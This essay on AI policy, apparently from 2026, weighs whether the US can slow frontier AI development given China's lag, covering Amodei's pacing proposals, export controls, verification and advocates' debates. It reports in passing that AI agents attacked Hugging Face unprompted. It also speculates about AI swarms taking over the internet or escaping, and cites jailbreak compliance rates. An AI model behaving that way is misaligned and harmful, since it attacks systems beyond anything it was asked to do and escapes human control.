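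Chinese leaders might take an American slowdown as proof that the danger was real, as an opportunity to overtake, or as a trick. The reaction in September makes it most likely that they would see it as a trick at first, at least if the slowdown came with tighter export controls.

Claims that China is racing have the same weaknesses. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 predates modern chatbots, and the officials behind it were mainly interested in uses such as surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Chinese founders who promise AGI may be trying to attract investors and staff, as American founders do. And treating the lack of a visible programme as proof of a hidden one makes the claim impossible to disprove.

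Advocates of a slowdown should also avoid counting Chinese caution twice. Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind while working under whatever caution, poor funding and official indifference existed at the time, so their measured speed already includes those effects. Caution would slow them further only if it increased, and nobody has shown that an American slowdown would increase it. It is prudent to assume that China would continue at its present speed, except for any slowing from having fewer American advances to copy.

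Governments could watch for signs that the assumption was failing. ChinaTalk suggested that a change of course would be visible if the Chinese government or major investors began radically concentrating resources and changed their public tone. Large transfers of chips between companies would be more informative than speeches. A Chinese slowdown would be harder to detect, because a lab that releases no new model for six months may have stopped training or may be withholding its best work.

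## Can the US slow down only if China is slowed as well?

If China kept its present speed, the US could slow down only until its lead ran out. Some people who want a slowdown therefore make it conditional on China slowing down too. A shortage of chips could slow China without its consent, or the two governments could agree to hold back. Dario Amodei asks for both approaches.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei set out his plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

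His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
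3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, but he thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and either lose control of their systems or use them to dominate democracies militarily.

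Shultz objects that Amodei has no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI. That criticism is fair, but the limit does not depend on Chinese developers being unconcerned, because Amodei would fear a Chinese military advantage even if they were careful.

To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The administration restricted remote access two months later.

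### How much delay the lead allows

While China advances at full speed, the United States can delay its progress by no more than its lead, which is about seven months. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, so the lead would have to grow or China would have to slow down.

Rhodium Group draws the same conclusion from the position of Anthropic and the China hawks. If recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can pace itself only if China is slowed too, which is an argument for the strictest possible controls. Rhodium Group does not endorse the premise of this argument.

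Its scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much extra delay strict controls could provide. In 2027 the United States would have 12 times China's compute under strict enforcement and 7 times under the transactional approach. If American compute were the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave China with about 58 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so Chinese research would run at about 76 per cent of its speed under the transactional approach.

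If all Chinese progress came from China's own research, American developers could work at half speed for about 26 months before China caught up, which would delay their progress by 13 months. But Parrack's figures also suggest that copying provides nearly half of China's progress. If the chip shortage did not affect copying, China would still move at about 88 per cent of its normal speed, and American developers could delay their progress by only nine months before China caught up.

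Strict controls would therefore let the United States delay about two to six months longer without losing its lead. Stopping distillation could add more time. But even if the two measures produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic expects, the United States would have to build that lead before using it to slow down, and Amodei wants to begin slowing down now.

### The speed limit

Whether China also slows down matters much less if the US delay is short. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

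Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait, during which the company could still use its older models for research. Anthropic promised to try its own 14-day wait, which would apply to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

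The wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the total effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
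| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges. The first row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic put off one large training run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

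If China kept its normal speed, the 14-day wait would shorten the United States' seven-month lead by about one month. The longer wait would reduce the lead to between 2 and 3.5 months. On these estimates, the United States would stay ahead with either wait, so it could adopt either without slowing China first.

The longer wait might still be unwise if only the United States adopted it, because it is a milder version of the older-model rule that raised worldwide risk in Gan's model when China was racing.

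Amodei's answer to the China objection in his second essay is less strict than the condition that China must be slowed as well. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

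### Obstacles at home

Antitrust law might prevent American companies from agreeing to slow down together, because it is partly meant to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. In his interview with Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht notes that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to block such an agreement. Leicht also warns that if one major developer refused to take part, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

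A law would avoid the antitrust problem and bind every American developer. It would also address a concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, at a time when Anthropic was leading the competition and preparing to sell shares. In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and Rhodium Group reports that their leaders presented the result partly as a rebuke to the technology lobby. But Trump can veto a bill, and he has said he does not want a slowdown.

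He may object less to outside evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's.

### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

If the US and China agreed to slow equally, the slowdown would not use up the American lead and could last as long as the agreement did. Many campaigners want this. PauseAI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme organisation calling for a pause, primarily asks for an international treaty that China would also sign. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any plausible lead allows, and so would probably require a deal.

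Inspectors would first have to know how many chips each country has. Outside estimates of China's supply are far too rough to rule out a secret project, so China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones. That declaration could give American prosecutors evidence against the smugglers.

Chips rented abroad would be easier to check, because the US government could use its records from the November licensing rule and ask data centre operators for theirs. But large customers can conceal their identity by using subsidiaries, as ByteDance's purchases in Norway showed.

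Pacing is harder to verify than a complete pause, because an inspector who knows where the chips are cannot tell from that whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, for example, a company could use 15 per cent of its compute to make models more capable. An inspector would have to sort the company's computations by purpose, and some would be hard to classify.

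Embedded evaluators could check whether an American company is keeping to a limit. Leicht describes them as having access to the company's models, logs, processes and internal communications. Anthropic is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors such access, or DeepSeek to give it to Americans, because anyone with it could learn how to build the model. An international agreement would need methods that confirm a company is keeping to a limit without revealing its secrets.

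Many people who build frontier models want someone to develop such methods. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies the day after their statement appeared, and by 15 September it had nearly 1,400. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories called for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Leicht and Singer. They asked for the ability to slow down, so a signature doesn't show that someone wants a slowdown now.

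Singer says the science of verification is new and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. A treaty signed now would therefore have to rely heavily on trust and intelligence agencies. That might be enough for a short slowdown. If China secretly continued at full speed while the United States paused, it would close a seven-month lead in seven months, so inspectors would have to discover the cheating within a few months to leave time for a response.

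Agreements on how countries use AI demand less than agreements to slow its development. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Such a ban would not require either country to give up any progress in AI, so neither would fall behind if the other cheated.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments' talks in autumn 2026 followed this easier path. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same arrangements but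 called the technology "super intelligence".

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

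If an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, a quick warning through the incident channel might stop that country's government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

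Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the meeting's most specific outcome (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

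None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, but they give officials a reason to keep meeting. Exchanging test methods could also help both countries recognise a dangerous model. If Singer is right that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see evidence of danger, shared tests might make that happen sooner. But nobody can yet count on Chinese restraint when calculating how long the United States could slow down.

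### Containment or bargaining power?

Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while maintaining export controls, but these aims may conflict. China's commerce ministry called his first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. To Beijing, controls meant to make room for safety work look the same as controls meant to secure permanent dominance. A US government could also adopt controls for safety and later use them to secure that dominance.

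The controls might even provoke a confrontation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can put a reliable probability on this, but the danger would grow with the lead, so a policy of widening the lead as far as possible carries a risk that the calculations in months leave out.

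The reply is that a lead in compute gives the United States bargaining power. With few chips, China has less hope of winning a race and so more reason to agree to end it. The United States could also offer to lift its chip export controls in return. If it lifted them first, it would be asking China to slow down just as catching up became easier.

This reply is persuasive only if Washington is willing to trade away the controls. Selling China chips in exchange for a slowdown would be risky, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Renting compute to Chinese companies would be safer, since American providers could cut off access if China broke the agreement. Chinese officials would see that they could lose access, and might consider the offer worth little.

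The bargaining power may also be temporary. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strong growth in Chinese chip production would shrink the American advantage by 2030 even under strict enforcement. A larger lead could make the United States less willing to bargain, as in Goldstein and Salib's footrace, where the runner who is far ahead is the one with a reason to keep running.

Events in November offer some evidence that controls and talks can coexist. The administration announced its rule on remote access four days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of a fragile détente. The leaders also agreed only to things that required them to give up little, so the meeting did not show whether China would accept a slowdown while the controls remained.

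Lifland would put the steps in a different order from Amodei. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China.

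An American pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would give up part of its lead. A short pause would still leave it ahead, since about four months of a seven-month lead would remain after a three-month pause even if China continued at full speed. Deciding whether to extend the pause would be harder than starting it if the talks were making progress but had not yet produced an agreement.

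To try this, Washington could keep its existing controls during the talks and announce which ones it would relax in return for limits that inspectors could verify. Beijing could then test whether the controls were really about safety. The two governments have not yet publicly linked the controls to such limits. Xinhua's list of the September agreements does not mention chips, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

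## How did AI safety advocates respond to these arguments?

Amodei wants to protect the American lead while slowing down, and Lifland would pause first and then negotiate. Their dispute is part of an older one among AI safety advocates, the researchers, campaigners and funders who worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Few of them deny that China is behind, but they disagree about what that implies. Some think the lead is large enough to allow safety rules, while others want to widen it before giving any of it up. Another group opposes racing in principle, and campaigners for a pause mostly want one that also binds China.

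### Safety rules as a small expense

In a 2025 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used China's lag to defend regulation, and estimated that current safety proposals would add only one or two per cent to the cost of training a model. He also wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because people who take superintelligence seriously do not want dictators to have it. He accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race, so his case does not depend on what Beijing wants.

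Alexander called some opponents of regulation inconsistent. David Sacks, for example, opposed safety rules because of China but also worked to loosen export controls. On Alexander's reading of Institute for Progress projections, selling China advanced Nvidia chips could cut America's advantage in newly added compute from 10 to 30 times to about twice, far more than the safety rules would. Some people defend chip sales by arguing that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Alexander says they drop this argument when he asks whether America should then adopt much stricter safety rules, which would also leave its developers with fewer chips.

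He thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would hurt or help America's position. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which could make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Safety advocates also want chips that governments can locate, which would make smuggling harder. A modest rule that prevented an accident might also spare the industry a harsher law passed in a panic. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and a company can report its security practices without improving them.

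Alexander worries more about rules on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. He fears that such rules would discourage small organisations from using AI, and he expects China to compete hardest in using it. Ding expects China to be weak at this. Either view is a reason to regulate a few frontier companies rather than everyone who uses their products.

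In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026) extended the argument from rules to a slowdown. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, argued that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate. The post first claimed that China had fallen further behind than predicted in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast written as a story. A reader replied that the forecast had put China six months behind in mid-2026, which was about right. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 23 October, and an American model had first beaten its score on Epoch AI's index six months earlier, on 23 April.

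Abu Baker corrected the post but kept the conclusion, which still holds because a one-month halt would use up only a sixth of a six-month lead. The reader also pointed out that in the story, China gets to within two months of the United States after stealing an American model. A theft like that would make even a short slowdown much riskier.

### A lead to widen first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted most of the same facts in *Situational Awareness* (2024) but drew a more alarming conclusion. He judged the best Chinese models to be no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and did not think China had driven any recent breakthroughs. But he expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders believed in AGI. He thought it could build more data centres than the United States and steal the algorithms.

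His evidence was that China could already make chips good enough for AI, though nobody knew how many, and that in ten years it had built about as much electrical capacity as the United States had in total. He thought American laboratories were so insecure that China could easily steal their methods. He said Beijing might stifle its own developers with regulation, but he would not count on it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast about chips has so far been too favourable to China. He thought there was a reasonable chance that China would make AI chips at scale within a few years, but in 2026 Huawei was still expected to produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. His point about stolen methods has held up better, since Chinese developers appear to have gained a lot from distillation.

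Aschenbrenner thought developers might need to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems were safe. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do so, which he thought would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. By this reasoning, the present US lead of about seven months is barely enough, since a six-month halt would reduce it to about one month.

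He feared losing because he expected superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared a lead of one to three years with the advantage of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, when weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced helped it win a ground war in 100 hours. Anyone who accepts this comparison will want a large margin for error. But the comparison depends on armies being able to build and deploy new weapons as fast as AI can design them, and Ding's history of electricity gives reason to doubt that they can.

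Amodei took a similar position in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". According to Transformer, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. The democracies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior, AI-equipped military alliance. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, the American research institute.

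In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic added that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to be most productive when the United States has a large lead.

The paper cites weaker safeguards at Chinese laboratories as evidence that it matters who leads. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests as of 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.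 Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove whatever safeguards they have.

This is good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but it doesn't show that a larger lead would make American developers more careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and that pressure would remain even if China were two years behind. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when no Chinese model matched the best American ones.

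Ding makes a related criticism in ChinAI. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that when competitors hide their progress, adding more of them can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how much their ability affects who wins. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. He also notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's new paper puts it in 2028. A country that keeps widening its lead because it expects the decisive moment in two years may never use that lead.

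Four months after the paper, Amodei did decide to use the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explained why he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 they were worth studying. This is a reason to save a lead for later, and it explains how someone could oppose a slowdown in 2023 and propose one in 2026 without changing his mind about China.

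### Refusing to race

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interests. By racing they mean developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They start with the usual case for racing, a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. They revise the values of two outcomes. The table applies their numbers to the United States, with higher numbers being better.

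| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US does not race | 3 | 0 |
| US races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

AI safety advocates see less value in a race between the US and China because they think it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including an AI takeover, a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI, and a nuclear crisis. They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And tests that reveal a danger are of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

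AI safety advocates see less value in racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate its rivals. A small lead may not be enough, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. If AI improved so fast that the lead became enormous, its developers would also be more likely to lose control of it.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a strict sense, because racing never leaves the United States worse off. If China does not race, the United States gets a payoff of 3 either way. If China does race, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

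The argument works only if American restraint makes China less likely to race. If China would race with probability *p* when the United States races and *q* when it does not, then racing is worth 3 − 2*p* to the United States on average, and restraint 3 − 3*q*. Restraint is better if *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. For example, if China were 90 per cent likely to race against a racing America, American restraint would have to bring that below 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little.

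They do give reasons to expect such an effect. If the US raced, that would suggest to Beijing that it had to race too, and they share Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China was not yet racing. They also recommend agreements that inspectors could verify and governments could enforce. They are more hesitant about a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that each country deter the other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. That might buy time, but a threat to bomb data centres could start a war.

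They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They mention that human extinction could be far worse than domination by a rival, so a race between the two countries might be worse than losing to a rival. But China racing alone could also cause extinction, so American restraint would not remove that danger.

The paper also offers less support for a slowdown than its title suggests. A country can decline to race and still develop AI at an ordinary commercial pace. Anyone who wants the United States to go slower than that also has to argue how much of its lead it can give up.

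Some forum writers have questioned whether a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. They argue that if developers are likely to lose control of superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it. A ruling party obsessed with keeping power, they add, might even be quicker than Washington to shut down a system that threatened its rule. Others reply that officials in authoritarian states tend to hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl, and that a worried Chinese engineer could not safely go to the press. The case for indifference is much weaker if developers do keep control, because the outcome would then depend on how a government used the power.

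### A halt that binds both countries

PauseAI avoids most of the dispute because its main demand is an international treaty. In a reply to the China objection, quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, PauseAI says it expects China to want to sign if the treaty can be enforced and guarantees that other countries will stop too. Alexander says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

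The China objection is a poor reply to PauseAI's main demand, since a treaty that worked would leave the American lead intact. The demand also doesn't depend on any of the four claims about China. PauseAI does need to answer whether China would sign a treaty and comply with it. It is also unclear what the group would want if China refused.

Aschenbrenner called hopes for such a treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that it might never recover from falling a few months behind, so it would be strongly tempted to cheat and would expect others to do the same. He thought the United States should first win a commanding lead and then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI in return for restraint, much as it did with nuclear technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that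 the risks cannot be reduced enough without cooperation.

The employees of frontier companies who asked for tools to pace AI also wanted an international effort. *Pacing the Frontier*, their July 2026 statement, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support the work. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

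Someone can sign that statement without thinking that China is far behind, cautious or dependent on American research. This probably helps explain its wide support, and it means the signatures are not evidence that AI researchers believe these claims about China.

### Did advocates underestimate China?

Many AI safety advocates debate on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but direct replies there to the 2023 essay by Toner and colleagues are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that members ignored the essay, because they were debating the same claims in other contexts.

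One popular source was the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. In *The State of Chinese AI*, he set out what he called an "extreme bear case" to counter claims that China was six months behind and about to leap ahead. He suspected that some advanced chips were cheap in China mostly because few people there wanted them.

Gwern's remarks about the drawbacks of an American AI race were well received on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Larks (2024) reposted them in November 2024 as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern had drawn on a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had praised Chinese science for years but now described its culture as "mafia"-like.

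A commenter on Larks's post checked the transcript and found that Gwern had left out a good deal. Hsu had also reported "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors that the United States could not stop China's rise, and that China would manage to train its AI despite the chip controls. Forum readers had thus received third-hand evidence that was more pessimistic about China's AI prospects than the original, two months before DeepSeek released R1.

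In 2025, the forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accused the community of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It collected old statements, including one that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete to develop AGI. It asked how many people had supported a pause because they thought only Western labs mattered.

Several of the advocates who had been criticised replied. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, had said on a podcast that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He answered that only American companies were driving the race when he said this, and that others had since joined, as he had feared. This is a reasonable defence of an old remark, but a slowdown might last for years, so any plan for one has to allow for China's position changing again.

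A writer who posts as Garrison said he had never claimed that China was not racing. He had only pointed out that a member of a US government commission said it was, and that the commission's report contained no evidence for this. He would accept that a country was racing if it did something dramatic, such as gathering large amounts of compute into a state-owned or state-contracted project. The post's author thought this missed the point, because China had caught up regardless of what its government intended. "Caught up" was an exaggeration, but the author was right that China's speed matters more to anyone planning a slowdown than whether it meets a definition of racing.

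Other commenters defended the original reasoning. One wrote that China still lacked compute and that the Party still valued stability. Another agreed that people had been wrong about how far behind China was, but said this did not prove China would refuse to slow down. Both points are correct. The post showed that some well-known advocates had been overconfident, but not how many had based their support for a pause on that mistake.

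### Funders and think tanks

Some people who worried about catastrophic risk also helped write US policy on China. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the October 2022 chip controls partly to officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers.

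CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer argues that these institutions, along with technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, shaped the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI.

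Open Philanthropy had close links with AI companies too. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Ding complains in ChinAI that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper on China, including former Biden officials, now work at the company or hope to.

The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article is therefore written by one group of the foundation's grantees about another, though this does not discredit it, and it is critical of the foundation's influence.

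The grants are evidence of influence, but they do not show that the money determined anyone's conclusions. Toner was at CSET when she argued that fear of China should not stop Congress from regulating AI. Her position is compatible with chip controls, since a government can restrict exports and regulate AI at home. Alexander treats the connection as a credit to the movement, citing a Washington Examiner article that linked effective altruists to some of the strongest bills for preserving American supremacy in AI.

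The connection had a drawback for advocates of regulation. Once officials believed that the first country to build AGI might dominate the world, opponents could use that belief against any safety rule that caused a delay. The investor Marc Andreessen did so in an essay that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

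Some people who warned about China have profited from the warning. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy companies. But the fear of authoritarian AI does not depend on anyone's business interests, and Transformer accepts that some believers have legitimate concerns.

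Anthropic and Aschenbrenner fear that AI would remove an old limit on dictatorship. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, and that AI could do this work instead. It cites China's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic police and soldiers would never join a coup or a revolt. He writes that he defends democracy because nobody knows what the right values are, so societies have to be able to correct their mistakes.

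Ding shares the concern about surveillance but doubts that strong Chinese AI would spread repression around the world. He compares that prediction to the earlier hope that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. His criticism applies to the export of repression, not to the worry that AI could make an existing dictatorship permanent. People with that worry have a sincere reason to hesitate before giving up any of the American lead.

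### The proposals of autumn 2026

Safety advocates broadly welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, but thought he was asking for too little. Lifland called the second essay a step in the right direction. He supported its plans for risk assessments, compulsory testing and outside evaluators embedded in companies. He also agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. Amodei wanted a clear procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland thought the science of risk assessment was too immature to avoid disputed judgements, but he preferred those to letting companies judge their own work.

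Lifland mainly objected that Amodei seemed to think the United States could make the risks very small largely on its own. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI doing much of the research. If he is right, no plausible lead would be long enough, and the China objection would apply to Amodei's plan after all.

They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would block models that reached dangerous levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, while a cap requires someone to check how companies use their chips. A cap would make it easier to predict how much of its lead the United States was giving up.

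Mowshowitz endorsed Amodei's reply to the China objection. He also endorsed the three bills Amodei wanted Congress to pass, based on what he knew of them. He strongly agreed that a federal law should leave states free to adopt stricter safety rules and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

Distrust of the people making these arguments was common. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he did not want to entrust the solution to Amodei, whose company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

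Mowshowitz called even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly so that its good practices will spread to other companies, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages rivals to hurry towards superintelligence, and says Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down alone and still influence the industry. It might fall behind OpenAI or Google, but the United States would keep its lead over China.
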